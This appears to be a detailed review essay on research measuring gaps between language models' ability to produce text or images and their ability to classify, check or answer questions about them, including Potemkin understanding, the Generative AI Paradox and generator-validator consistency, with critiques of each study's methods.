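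The results suggest that the subjectivity of the labels matters. Classification was worst for the biases, where the labels are most subjective. According to the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when it wrote examples of biases or edited posts, yet its classifications disagreed with the labels about 31% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with 41% of the labels for biases and only 9% of those for game theory, where definitions are mathematical. The labels may not be the whole explanation, because a clear example may be easier to write than a borderline one is to judge.

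Labeling errors probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if the psychologists were right only 70% of the time, correcting for this would reduce the models' average error rate on the biases from 35% to about 23%, assuming that the models' errors are independent of the psychologists'. The models also had a 21% error rate in game theory. The Reddit labels make the overall figure unreliable, but the gap would remain without them.

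### Does the model contradict itself?

Mancoridis and colleagues used the checking task to find out whether models that misapply a concept are following a consistent wrong rule. Nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept and then judged their own texts. A model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then deny that they are one.

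The incoherence score is the share of cases in which a model contradicts itself, doubled so that random guessing scores 1. In the conference version, scores range from 0.02 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, with an average of 0.22. This means that GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and the average model in 11%. The two lowest scores belong to reasoning models. In game theory alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, no better than random guessing.

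Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence and not just from wrong but consistent interpretations. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose incoherence scores are both above 0.6. It fits the other models less well, since their average is 0.11. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a potemkin rate of 0.54 for classification but an incoherence score of 0.09, so it often misclassified other people's examples but rarely contradicted itself about its own. Either a consistent but wrong rule or faulty labels would produce this pattern.

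The two tests also use different examples. A model choosing its own haiku or slant rhyme can pick an easy one, and agreement about easy examples is weak evidence about difficult ones. But some contradictions may come from failed writing. If a model tries to write a game without a dominant strategy, gets the numbers wrong and later judges the result correctly, the test records incoherence although the verdict was right. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often a model gives two different verdicts when it judges the same text twice, so the score also includes ordinary sampling variation.

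The result also causes difficulty for the framework, which treats an interpretation as a function that gives each string exactly one verdict. If a model writes a poem as a haiku and then classifies it as not a haiku, no single function describes the model, and it is unclear what its interpretation is.

### The automated lower bound

Experts are expensive, so Mancoridis and colleagues also designed a test in which the model does nearly all the work. The test starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and rewrites each answer to contain a subtle error. The same model then grades both versions in a fresh prompt. It should accept the original answer and reject the altered one.

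The models' verdicts differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, which gives a rescaled rate of 0.62. The rescaled rates for individual models ranged from 0.36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. If the model rejects its own original answer, it misunderstood something either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right. There must also be some wrong answers that the model accepts, which the test doesn't count, so the true rate should be higher.

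The reasoning establishes that something went wrong each time, but not that the cause was a misunderstanding of the concept. In the paper's illustration, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that they are third cousins. When grading this answer, the model marked it wrong, but the answer is right because the two people share great-great-grandparents. The grading error might have come from a confused idea of cousins or just from miscounting a generation.

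Contradictions can have other harmless causes. The model may have written an ambiguous question with two defensible answers. The grading instructions require answers to be "completely correct", including their reasoning, so the model can reject a correct result because of one weak sentence of explanation. When altering an answer, the model may also fail to introduce a real error and then rightly accept what it wrote.

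Whether 31% is still a lower bound then depends on two unknown numbers: how many misunderstandings the test misses, and how many contradictions have other causes. The figure is too low if the missed misunderstandings outnumber the contradictions with other causes, and too high if there are fewer of them. Mancoridis and colleagues give a reason to think that the test misses some misunderstandings, but they treat the number of contradictions with other causes as zero because they count every error as a misunderstanding. If slips and ambiguous questions don't count as misunderstandings, 31% is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

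The published rates also combine two failures, overlooking errors and contradicting one's own answers. A model that accepted every answer would misjudge exactly the altered half and score 1, although it never contradicted an answer it had meant to be correct. Gemini's 0.86 might therefore come mainly from overlooking subtle errors. This would help explain why the two automated tests rank the models so differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have by far the highest incoherence scores, but they are among the three best models on this test.

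### Questions from the model's own explanation

*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) used a similar idea but began with a full explanation instead of an exam question. The study used 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A model wrote a detailed explanation of each concept, then wrote multiple-choice questions and their correct answers based only on that explanation. It also rephrased each question three times. Later, it answered the questions without seeing the explanation.

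Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro tested five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. The models answered questions noticeably worse than their fluent explanations would suggest. The researchers take this as evidence of fundamental limits in how models represent knowledge and reason.

The model writes its own answer key, and no person checks it. The sample question about graph theory asks for its "key characteristics" and lists ten options, five of which are correct according to the key. One of the five, that graph theory includes the study of complete graphs, is true but debatable as a key characteristic. GPT-4o chose exactly the five options in its own key. If a model must match the whole set and agrees with the key on each of the ten options with probability 0.95, it succeeds only 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. A low rate of disagreement on individual options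 can therefore produce a large gap.

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro list incomplete explanations, ambiguous questions and weak reasoning as possible causes of a low score. They maintain that the test is still informative because the same model produces all three. That is fair if the aim is to measure how consistent a model's outputs are with one another, but a low score doesn't show which ability failed. The scores correlated with ordinary MMLU-Pro results at *r* = 0.361, so one accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

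They also measured whether models gave the same answer to a question and its three rephrasings. The formula is

1 − (number of different answers − 1) / (number of answers)

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro describe a score of 0 as complete disagreement, but with four answers the lowest possible score is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.97 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.85. A question that gets two different answers scores 0.75, so an average of 0.85 would result if 60% of the questions got two different answers and the rest got only one. Some of the gap between explaining and answering could therefore come from sensitivity to wording.

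### Physical concepts drawn as grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) tested people on the same task as the models, which was the largest omission in the Potemkin study. The title refers to a description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns of words without understanding them. The researchers, from Tencent and two universities, chose 52 concepts from school physics, including gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light.

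The models could identify and describe the concepts well. When given a Wikipedia definition without the words that would reveal the answer, GPT-4 picked the right concept in 95.0% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 97.3%. Human judges found no factual errors in either model's descriptions.

In the harder task, a model received three pairs of coloured grids, as pictures or as tables of numbers. Each pair showed a situation before and after a change. For gravity, an object near the top of the first grid might be at the bottom of the second. The model had to choose which of four concepts the pairs illustrated. One set of puzzles was drawn to represent the concepts. Another used grids from ARC, an existing test of abstract reasoning, that had reminded the researchers' annotators of physical concepts.

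| | Specially drawn puzzles (test set) | Reused ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5, tables of numbers | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, pictures | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o3-mini, tables of numbers | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, tables of numbers | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |

Three annotators who had not helped design the task attempted each puzzle, and they could look up concepts they were unsure of. The error rate on the specially drawn puzzles, corrected for guessing among four options, was 0.71 for the best model and 0.14 for the annotators. GPT-3.5 described the concepts as accurately as GPT-4 but only guessed at the puzzles, so the quality of a model's description did not predict whether it could recognise the concept in a grid.

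One objection is that language models rarely see physics presented as coloured squares. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* tests this in several ways. GPT-4o described the shapes, colours and positions of objects in the grids correctly 86.7% of the time. If each of the three pairs had one object and the errors were independent, GPT-4o would describe all three correctly about 65% of the time. Guessing on the rest would raise its accuracy to 74%, far above its actual 45%. But many puzzles contain more objects, so misperception could explain more of the gap than this calculation suggests.

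Practice did not help either. GPT-4 got slightly worse when its prompt included solved puzzles about other concepts. Training two small open models on grids made no clear difference, though they had been guessing beforehand and may have been too weak to benefit. Having definitions of the concepts in its context was also evidently not enough for GPT-4o to apply them. When it had to describe each of the four concepts before choosing, its accuracy on the development set of specially drawn puzzles fell from 52.3% to 46.0%.

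DeepSeek-R1's uneven results suggest another cause of failure. R1 looked for an exact rule that would predict every square of the second grid. This approach works for ARC puzzles, which have such rules, but the specially drawn puzzles often have none. R1 did badly on them partly because it treated them as if they did, which is a different problem from lacking the concept of gravity.

Recognising gravity in a grid is also further from ordinary use of the concept than recognising a haiku, because it requires an analogy between squares and falling objects. People's high scores show that they find the analogy easy, so the study is good evidence that these models could not use the concepts as flexibly as people can. Whether understanding gravity requires that flexibility depends on how demanding a definition of understanding one uses.

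### Giving the model the knowledge

The models in the Potemkin tables date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published results on that benchmark for 2026 models. *KLEAR* (2026), a study with a related aim, tested eight models in Korean on questions that require the same knowledge but increasing amounts of application. None of the eight did better at the highest level of application than at the middle one.

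In its most useful experiment, the researchers put the relevant knowledge in the prompt, whereas the other studies try to infer whether a model has that knowledge by checking whether it can state it. At the middle level this resolved most errors, and seven of the eight models reached an accuracy between 83.3% and 100%. At the highest level accuracy still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised these scores by another 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points.

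Errors made when the model is given the knowledge are stronger evidence of a separate difficulty with application than errors made after a correct definition, because the model doesn't have to recall the knowledge. The difficulty also varies greatly between models. When given the knowledge, the weakest model got more than a third of the hardest questions wrong, and the best got about one in seventeen wrong.

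## Producing a text and answering questions about it

*The Generative AI Paradox*, which Peter West and colleagues posted in 2023 and presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, questions whether a model that writes a story knows what happens in it. Writing a new story might seem to show more understanding than defining the haiku, because a model may have read thousands of definitions of the haiku and could recite one, while a new story is harder to recite. The paper's subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", plays on the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman's remark implies that creating is necessary for understanding, and West and colleagues deny that it is also sufficient.

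They state the hypothesis as a formula:

g(human, t) = g(m_g, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(m_u, t) > ε

Here t is a task, g is a score for producing something, and u is a score for understanding it. The model m_g produces the output and m_u answers questions about it; for text they are the same model. The margin ε only has to be reasonably large. The hypothesis is that if people and a model are equally good at producing something, people will be clearly better at understanding it. Suppose GPT-4 writes an acceptable summary for 90% of articles and picks the right summary from a list 70% of the time. If people who write equally well pick the right one 95% of the time, the difference is 25 percentage points, and the hypothesis holds for any ε smaller than that.

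The formula compares models with people, so a model can fit it even if it understands better than it produces. For example, a model that scored 60% for writing and 80% for choosing would fit if people who also scored 60% for writing scored 95% for choosing.

### Choosing the right answer

West and colleagues use the term selective evaluation for a test in which a model does the same task twice, once by writing an answer and once by choosing from a list. In one item, Austin had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink, and the model had to explain why he did this. Its written answer was sensible: Austin probably wanted to relax. But it chose "go to the bar" when the options were "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink".

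West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading, summarising, common sense and inference. Crowd workers judged whether the written answers were acceptable and also took the multiple-choice tests. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them from a list. Both models did so on 7 datasets.

On XSUM, a dataset of articles with short summaries, GPT-4 chose the correct summary every time when the wrong options were summaries of unrelated articles. With harder wrong options, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people stayed consistently accurate. To make each harder option, the researchers replaced up to two names or other details in the article with others of the same kind from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version.

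Guessing gives 50% with two options and 20% with five, so a score of 19% suggests that something biased GPT-4 towards the wrong summaries. The cause may be their style, since GPT-4 had written them. In a separate comparison, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because they were longer, more elegant and more informative. If GPT-4 chose summaries because they were better written, it failed to check them against the article, but it may not have misread the article.

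Long inputs probably explain part of the drop. GPT-4 did much worse on XSUM than on FaithDial, the other dataset with specially made hard options, and the researchers noticed that most errors involved long material. Length alone can't be the cause, because GPT-4 made no errors with the easy options. But it only had to recognise the topic to answer those, while the hard options required finding one or two details in a long article. Testing hard options on short articles would have separated the effect of length from the effect of harder options.

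### Questions about the model's own text

In interrogative evaluation, a model writes a text and then answers questions about it, with the text still in its context. For XSUM, the model received a summary, wrote an article to fit it, and was then asked to pick the best summary of that article. West and colleagues used only texts that people had judged correct. Both models they tested made frequent errors, and crowd workers answered more accurately although they had not written the texts.

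In the interrogative test, the text was in the context, so the models did not have to recall it. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro withheld the model's explanation when they asked questions about it, so their test also measured recall. An error in the interrogative test is a failure of reading, so it is better evidence that a model can write a passage without comprehending it.

The published examples are less convincing than the overall result. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "saving money and sketching designs" before Bob, the architect, sketches a country house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered once. West and colleagues count this as an error because Bob had sketched many designs over the years, but the story describes only one sketch by Bob, and a careful human reader might well give the same answer. They also mark GPT-4 wrong for suggesting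 that the plumbing came after the walls and roof, because builders usually install it before the walls, but the story doesn't specify the order.

In a clearer case, GPT-4 gave conflicting answers to questions about a spaceship story. It said first that three scientists studied blueprints before deciding to build the ship, and then that they studied them because they were planning to build it. The researchers wrote these questions by hand and selected ones that GPT-4 got wrong.

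In an experiment with stricter instructions, the gap was often reversed. West and colleagues asked GPT-4 for texts such as a sentence of exactly 82 characters, or a ten-word sentence whose third word was "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its text met the requirement than at meeting it. Such requirements are easy to check one by one but hard to plan for, so whether a model is better at producing text or understanding it depends partly on the task.

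West and colleagues suggest several causes but test none of them. Training directly rewards models for reproducing text and encourages understanding only where it helps with that. Models imitate the writing of many authors at once, which may favour style over consistent detail. They are also trained on so much text that they can reuse existing solutions where a person would have to reason. Finally, developers may favour generation because it is harder for people and therefore more valuable.

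### How the study measured people

The hypothesis is about people as much as models, but the two did not go through the same procedure.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | Workers judged the model's answers | Workers judged the datasets' reference answers |
| Choosing answers | The model's choice | Majority choice of three workers |
| Questions about a model's text | Measured | Measured |
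| Questions about their own text | Measured (it is the same text) | Assumed to be almost perfect |

The top row is a weak measure of how well people write, because nobody wrote new answers for the study. The reference answer to the question about Austin is "Settle down", which works as an option in a test but explains someone's behaviour poorly. If people trying to write a good answer would do better than that, the models may not have outperformed people at writing. People would then be better at both tasks, and there would be no paradox.

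Taking the majority vote of three workers favours people, because it would raise an accuracy of 85% on two-choice questions to about 94% if the workers' errors were independent. The workers were also the 130 best performers in a qualification round. A fairer comparison would have used single workers, or taken the majority of three answers from each model.

West and colleagues defend the last assumption by noting that workers did better than the models even on texts the workers had not written. It is plausible that people can answer simple questions about their own stories, but researchers can easily overestimate how well people read. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examines an earlier study in which people had outperformed language models on supposedly simple English sentences, and concludes that the study's design and scoring overestimated people's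 comprehension and underestimated the models'. People and the weaker models both had particular trouble with actions that could be mutual, such as kissing. The questions about Bob's sketches are no clearer than those sentences, and nobody has tested how well people answer such questions about stories they wrote themselves.

### Pictures from one system, answers from another

For images, West and colleagues used Midjourney to generate pictures and other systems to interpret them, because image generators of the time were weak at interpretation. Their formula allows m_g and m_u to differ, but this setup does not measure a gap within one model, since a failure by the interpreting system does not show what Midjourney can or can't do.

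Midjourney drew at least one picture that matched the prompt in 63% to 85% of cases, depending on the dataset. The interpreting systems, which were versions of CLIP, chose which of two pictures fitted a caption. The best version on each dataset was right 85% to 88% of the time, and people were right 93% to 100% of the time. One of the strongest versions was always right when the wrong picture came from an unrelated prompt, but was right about 69% of the time when the wrong picture was a failed attempt at the same prompt. That 69% accuracy is equivalent to an error rate of 0.62 after correcting for guessing between two options.

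In the image version of the oral exam, people answered 96% to 98% of questions about Midjourney's pictures correctly. The best version of BLIP-2, a fairly simple system, scored 85% to 91%, and Google's chatbot Bard scored only 56% to 74%.

The researchers did not ask anyone to draw. They assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney's style, which is surely true, but they scored Midjourney on whether its picture matched the prompt. One prompt was for a blue backpack and a red orange. Most people could make a crude crayon drawing that gets every detail right, so by the study's criterion they might also beat Midjourney at producing images.

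### Models that both draw and look

Many newer systems, called unified multimodal models, can both interpret and produce images, so the two abilities can be tested in the same model. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. For example, a tester might ask who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or request a photo of its author. GPT-5-mini judged the answers and agreed with human judges on 92% of a sample.

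They summarise the results in a gap score from 0 to 100, which is hard to interpret. One model, EMU3.5, failed 97% of the counting questions in words and all of them in pictures, and still received a gap score of 93. The published percentages make it possible to calculate the more direct measure, how often a model fails in one form after succeeding in the other:

| Model and subject | Words right | Picture right | Both right | Picture wrong when words right | Words wrong when picture right |
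|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, world knowledge | 88% | 59% | 52% | 41% | 11% |
| GPT-Image-1, world knowledge | 96% | 68% | 67% | 30% | 2% |
| Bagel, editing instructions | 59% | 76% | 46% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-Image-1, editing instructions | 96% | 90% | 86% | 10% | 5% |
| Bagel, reasoning | 36% | 5% | 2% | 93% | 54% |
| GPT-Image-1, reasoning | 73% | 56% | 51% | 30% | 9% |

The models mostly do worse in pictures than in words, although Bagel, an open model, often carried out an edit correctly but described it wrongly. On world knowledge, Bagel drew the right thing for 59% of the questions it had answered correctly in words and 53% of those it had answered wrongly, so its written answers hardly predicted whether its pictures would be right. The GPT rows need some caution, because in the study's illustrations the words come from GPT-5-mini and the pictures from GPT-Image-1.

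Even Bagel is not fully unified. *UniCorn* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bagel's components for understanding and generation as decoupled, and *GIR-Bench* (2025) suggests that in such designs too little of the language component's reasoning reaches the image generator. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained three models on false pairings, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker. Training on text hardly changed the images the models produced, and training on images hardly changed their text.

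Poor drawing also explains many failures. According to *UniMore* (2026), Bagel draws both requested objects in 88.5% of images but colours both correctly in only 53.75%. Asked for pink broccoli and a red sink, it drew the broccoli green. In *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether their own pictures matched the prompt. VILA-U rejected 58% of its pictures. A stronger outside model agreed with at least half of the rejections in every group of tasks, and sometimes with all of them. Most of the rejections were therefore correct, and the models could recognise mistakes they had made.

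This pattern is familiar in people. Most people can tell that a drawing of a horse is bad but can't draw a better one, and nobody concludes that they don't know what a horse looks like. A bad picture after a correct description is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. It also gives little support to the paradox West and colleagues propose, which requires models to understand less well than people who draw equally well.

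Han, Fang and colleagues came closest to repeating the oral exam with images. They had models draw a picture from a prompt and then answer questions about it. Bagel answered every question correctly for 36.6% of prompts, and another model, Janus-Pro, for 9.9%. The researchers graded answers against the prompt, so a model that was asked for broccoli in another color, drew it green and called it green would be marked wrong. A low score can therefore result from errors in drawing the picture or in interpreting it.

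### Drawing what the model cannot describe

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found a gap in the direction West and colleagues had predicted. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings violated about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions about 45%. For example, ChatGPT-5 accurately drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film, in which Harry holds a sword, but its description gave him a wand and included characters who are not on the poster.

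The size of the difference depends on the checklist. For every serious fabrication they found in either output, the researchers added an entry such as "Malfoy is not present in the poster". All of these fabrications were in the descriptions, so each one added a requirement that the description failed and the drawing usually passed. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than the seven-to-one ratio. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the same model weights produced both outputs.

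To remove that doubt, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models to draw 600 invented people from their names, changing only the weights of the language part. The models then drew the right hair, eyes and accessories fairly reliably. When given only the name and asked to pick the same features from a list, they were about a third as accurate and barely better than guessing.

A person who could paint such a portrait could look at it to see the eye colour, but the models had no picture in their context when they answered, and nobody had trained them to go from a name to a description. The experiment therefore shows only that they could not put into words what they had learned to draw, not that they were unable to interpret their own pictures. Aerni and colleagues suggest letting models picture a concept as part of their reasoning.

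Recent work finds gaps in both directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) broke 2,000 photographs into more than 31,000 single facts, such as the colour of a car. For each fact, they tested whether a model could recognise it in the photograph and whether it could draw it from a description. OmniGen drew some details that it failed to recognise, while Bagel recognised spatial relations that it failed to draw. Good scores on the two tasks were only weakly related to how well the results of the two tasks agreed. *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) describes the gaps as persistent and notes that learning to draw does little to improve understanding.

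Another October study, *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), gave eight models some image-editing requests that were impossible, for instance because the picture lacked the object to be edited. Models that edited well rarely detected the problem. They often described objects that were not there, or silently changed the request into one they could carry out.

Agreement between the two abilities can also mislead. *Unison* (2026) gives the example of a model that counts six people in a picture of five and then draws six. A test that counted only contradictions would miss this error.

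## Giving an answer and checking it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false, it replied "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* and report that even GPT-4's answers were consistent with its judgments of them only about three quarters of the time. Other researchers have found that models check answers better than they produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

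Both findings can be true because consistency and accuracy are different. Consistency is how often a model's verdict agrees with the answer it gave, and accuracy is how often its verdict agrees with the facts. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and then judge their own answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 50 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
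| Consistency (answers accepted) | 55% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 85% | 60% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 91% | 60% |

Model A contradicts itself 45 times and Model B never does, yet A is much the better checker. Because 40 of the answers are wrong, a perfect checker would have to reject 40 of them and could not be more than 60% consistent. If *g* is the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the model accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

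consistency = *g* · *a* + (1 − *g*) · *b*

accuracy of the verdicts = *g* · *a* + (1 − *g*) · (1 − *b*)

The two differ only in how they count wrong answers. Model A rejected a right answer in ten of its 45 contradictions, and only those ten resemble ChatGPT's mistake about 7 + 8.

### Asking a model to judge its own answers

The consistency in the table is the share of a model's own answers that it accepts. Li and colleagues considered this measure and rejected it, because a model that always says yes gets a perfect score. In their version, the prompt asks at random for a correct answer (*r* = 1) or a deliberately incorrect one (*r* = −1). The same model then judges the answer, and its verdict *v* is 1 for "correct" and −1 for "incorrect". The score for each pair is

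*c* = 1 if *v* = *r*, and 0 otherwise

A model that always says yes now scores 50%. When the task is to compare two texts, Li and colleagues shuffle the order of the texts instead.

GPT-4 was consistent in 95.3% of cases on trivia and 94.3% on rewriting a sentence in a given style, but only 75.6% on addition and subtraction and 62.0% on number puzzles. It averaged 75.8% over five tasks, slightly below GPT-3.5's 79.1%. Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 59.9% over six tasks. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's average corresponds to an inconsistency of 0.48.

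Like the incoherence score in the Potemkin study, this measure does not show which role failed. In one puzzle, the model must change a single number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total becomes 52. Changing the 4 to 1 works. If a model offers 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which comes to 61, and then rejects it, the test records an inconsistency even though the rejection is correct.

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) graded every answer themselves. GPT-4 answered 88% of their 905 trivia questions correctly, but its verdicts on other models' answers were right only 80% of the time on average. Most of the drop came from Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model that often added new questions to its answers. GPT-4's verdicts were 64% accurate for Vicuna-13B, compared with 88% for GPT-3.5 and 87% for Google's PaLM-2.

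The figures of 88% and 80% also have different baselines. A judge that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the model it judges, so it would have averaged about 64% on the three models GPT-4 judged. GPT-4 did well by that standard. PaLM-2 averaged 70% as a judge, slightly below the roughly 71% it would have scored by accepting every answer.

GPT-4 marked about 7.7% of its own correct answers as something other than correct. This includes verdicts of "partially correct" and "I don't know", so the rate of outright contradiction is lower. GPT-3.5 did the same for 18% of its correct answers, mostly by replying "I don't know", and PaLM-2 for about 4%. PaLM-2 was the most consistent by this measure, but it resembles Model B. On questions it had answered correctly, it accepted 262 of 313 wrong answers from other models (84%), compared with 20% for GPT-4.

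Oh and colleagues also considered it paradoxical that models often accepted correct answers to questions they had got wrong, as GPT-4 did in 35 of 45 cases. They call these verdicts unfaithful because the verdicts do not follow from what the model answered. But someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise the name Canberra, and if models likewise check answers better than they produce them, some verdicts of this kind are to be expected.

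Newer models still contradict themselves. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they wrote an example of a concept and then judged it. In another test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig also repeated a sample of the tests five times with identical prompts, a control the Potemkin study did not include. On average, 92% of the runs gave the most common result, so random variation explains only a small part of such a low score.

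Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as genuine. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for scores on medical exam questions. The correlation covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. They also acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a model's consistency as a sign of medical understanding.

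### Comparing scores for every candidate answer

Li and colleagues tried to remove the inconsistency through training. They had Alpaca-30B produce answers and verdicts, kept only the pairs in which the verdict agreed with the answer, and trained the model on those. Its consistency rose from 60% to more than 90%. Its answers and verdicts also became more accurate, although the training data didn't indicate which ones were right. The gain in accuracy is plausible because answers that a model accepts when checking them are more often right than its answers in general. For example, 91% of the answers Model A accepts are right.

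Such tests cover only the answers that a model gives. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the generator and validator agree about every candidate answer, including unlikely ones. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" was a rather improbable continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". For olives, "fruit" was the most probable continuation, but the model answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

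To measure this, Rodriguez and colleagues give each candidate two scores:

validator score = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

generator score = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the probability of the candidate's first token when the model answers the question. These scores are log-odds, which are 0 when both outcomes are equally likely. The gap is the extent to which the two sets of scores fail to correlate. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 for questions about categories, such as the poodle question, and 0.58 for synonyms.

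RankAlign, their training method, takes two question–answer pairs, *w* and *l*, where the generator gives *w* the higher probability. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β [log P(yes | *w*) − log P(yes | *l*)])

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the difference counts. The loss is small when the validator is also more likely to output "yes" for *w*, so training moves the validator towards ranking answers in the same order as the generator.

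Rodriguez and colleagues report that this closes the gap by 31.8% on average. That figure is a gain of 31.8 points in the correlation, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rather than a percentage of the gap. It matches the mean of Gemma-2-2B's gains on four tasks, which range from 17.8 points for categories to 53.9 for predicting the last word of a passage. On categories, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, which closes three quarters of the gap between 0.76 and 1.

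But agreement can improve while accuracy gets worse. After training, the Gemma model accepted 39.8% of correct trivia answers, down from 63.7%. The generator also ranked correct answers lower, by roughly the equivalent of a fall from second place to tenth. The Llama models in the study mostly kept the accuracy of their answers.

Three of the four RankAlign researchers later changed their minds about what agreement requires. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue against expecting raw generator and validator scores to match. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same event, so a good validator accepts both, but a good generator will usually produce "heart attack". Helium and oganesson are both correct examples of a noble gas, though hardly anyone would name oganesson.

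They work out what the relationship should be for an imaginary rational agent that assigns a probability to every possible list of valid answers. Its validator's probability for an answer *y*, written V(*y*), is the total probability of the lists that include *y*. To give an answer, the agent in effect draws one of these lists and names something on it, with common answers more likely than rare ones. G(*y*) is the probability that it names *y*. When asked for a wrong answer, the agent instead names something that is not on the list it drew, and G′(*y*) is the probability that it names *y*.

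It follows that G(*y*)/V(*y*) is how readily the agent names *y* when it takes *y* to be valid. Likewise, G′(*y*)/(1 − V(*y*)) is how readily it names *y* as a wrong answer when it takes *y* to be invalid. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

V(*y*) / (1 − V(*y*)) = [G(*y*) / G′(*y*)] · *r*

where *r* is the second readiness divided by the first. If a common word comes to mind equally easily as a right or a wrong answer, *r* is 1 and drops out. Here is an agent that is 95% sure of both gases:

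| | Helium | Oganesson |
|---|---|---|
| V, probability that it is a noble gas | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Readiness to name it | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| G, probability as a right answer | 0.38 | 0.0019 |
| G′, probability as a wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| G / G′ | 19 | 19 |
| V / (1 − V) | 19 | 19 |

The agent is 200 times as likely to name helium, but the last two rows show that it is perfectly coherent. The corrected generator score is therefore log G − log G′. A version that needs less computation subtracts the log-probability of the answer with no question in front of it.

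Applying the correction without further training removes part of the apparent gap. On a test of following instructions, the lower-compute version raised Gemma-2-9B's correlation from 0.16 to 0.44. Some of the incoherence found in earlier measurements was just the difference between common and rare wording. But on a programming test, the lower-compute version reduced a larger Gemma model's correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while the full version raised it slightly.

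The researchers then trained models so that the corrected score ranks answers in the same order as the validator, a method they call FLORA. Unlike RankAlign, it moves the generator towards the validator, which suits the tasks they chose because the validator was better on them. The correlation was up to 27 points higher than with the next-best method. The generator's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones improved by up to 7.3 points, and the validator did not get worse. However, on the programming test with another model, Qwen-3.5-9B, ordinary training on labelled examples ranked the answers better than FLORA did.

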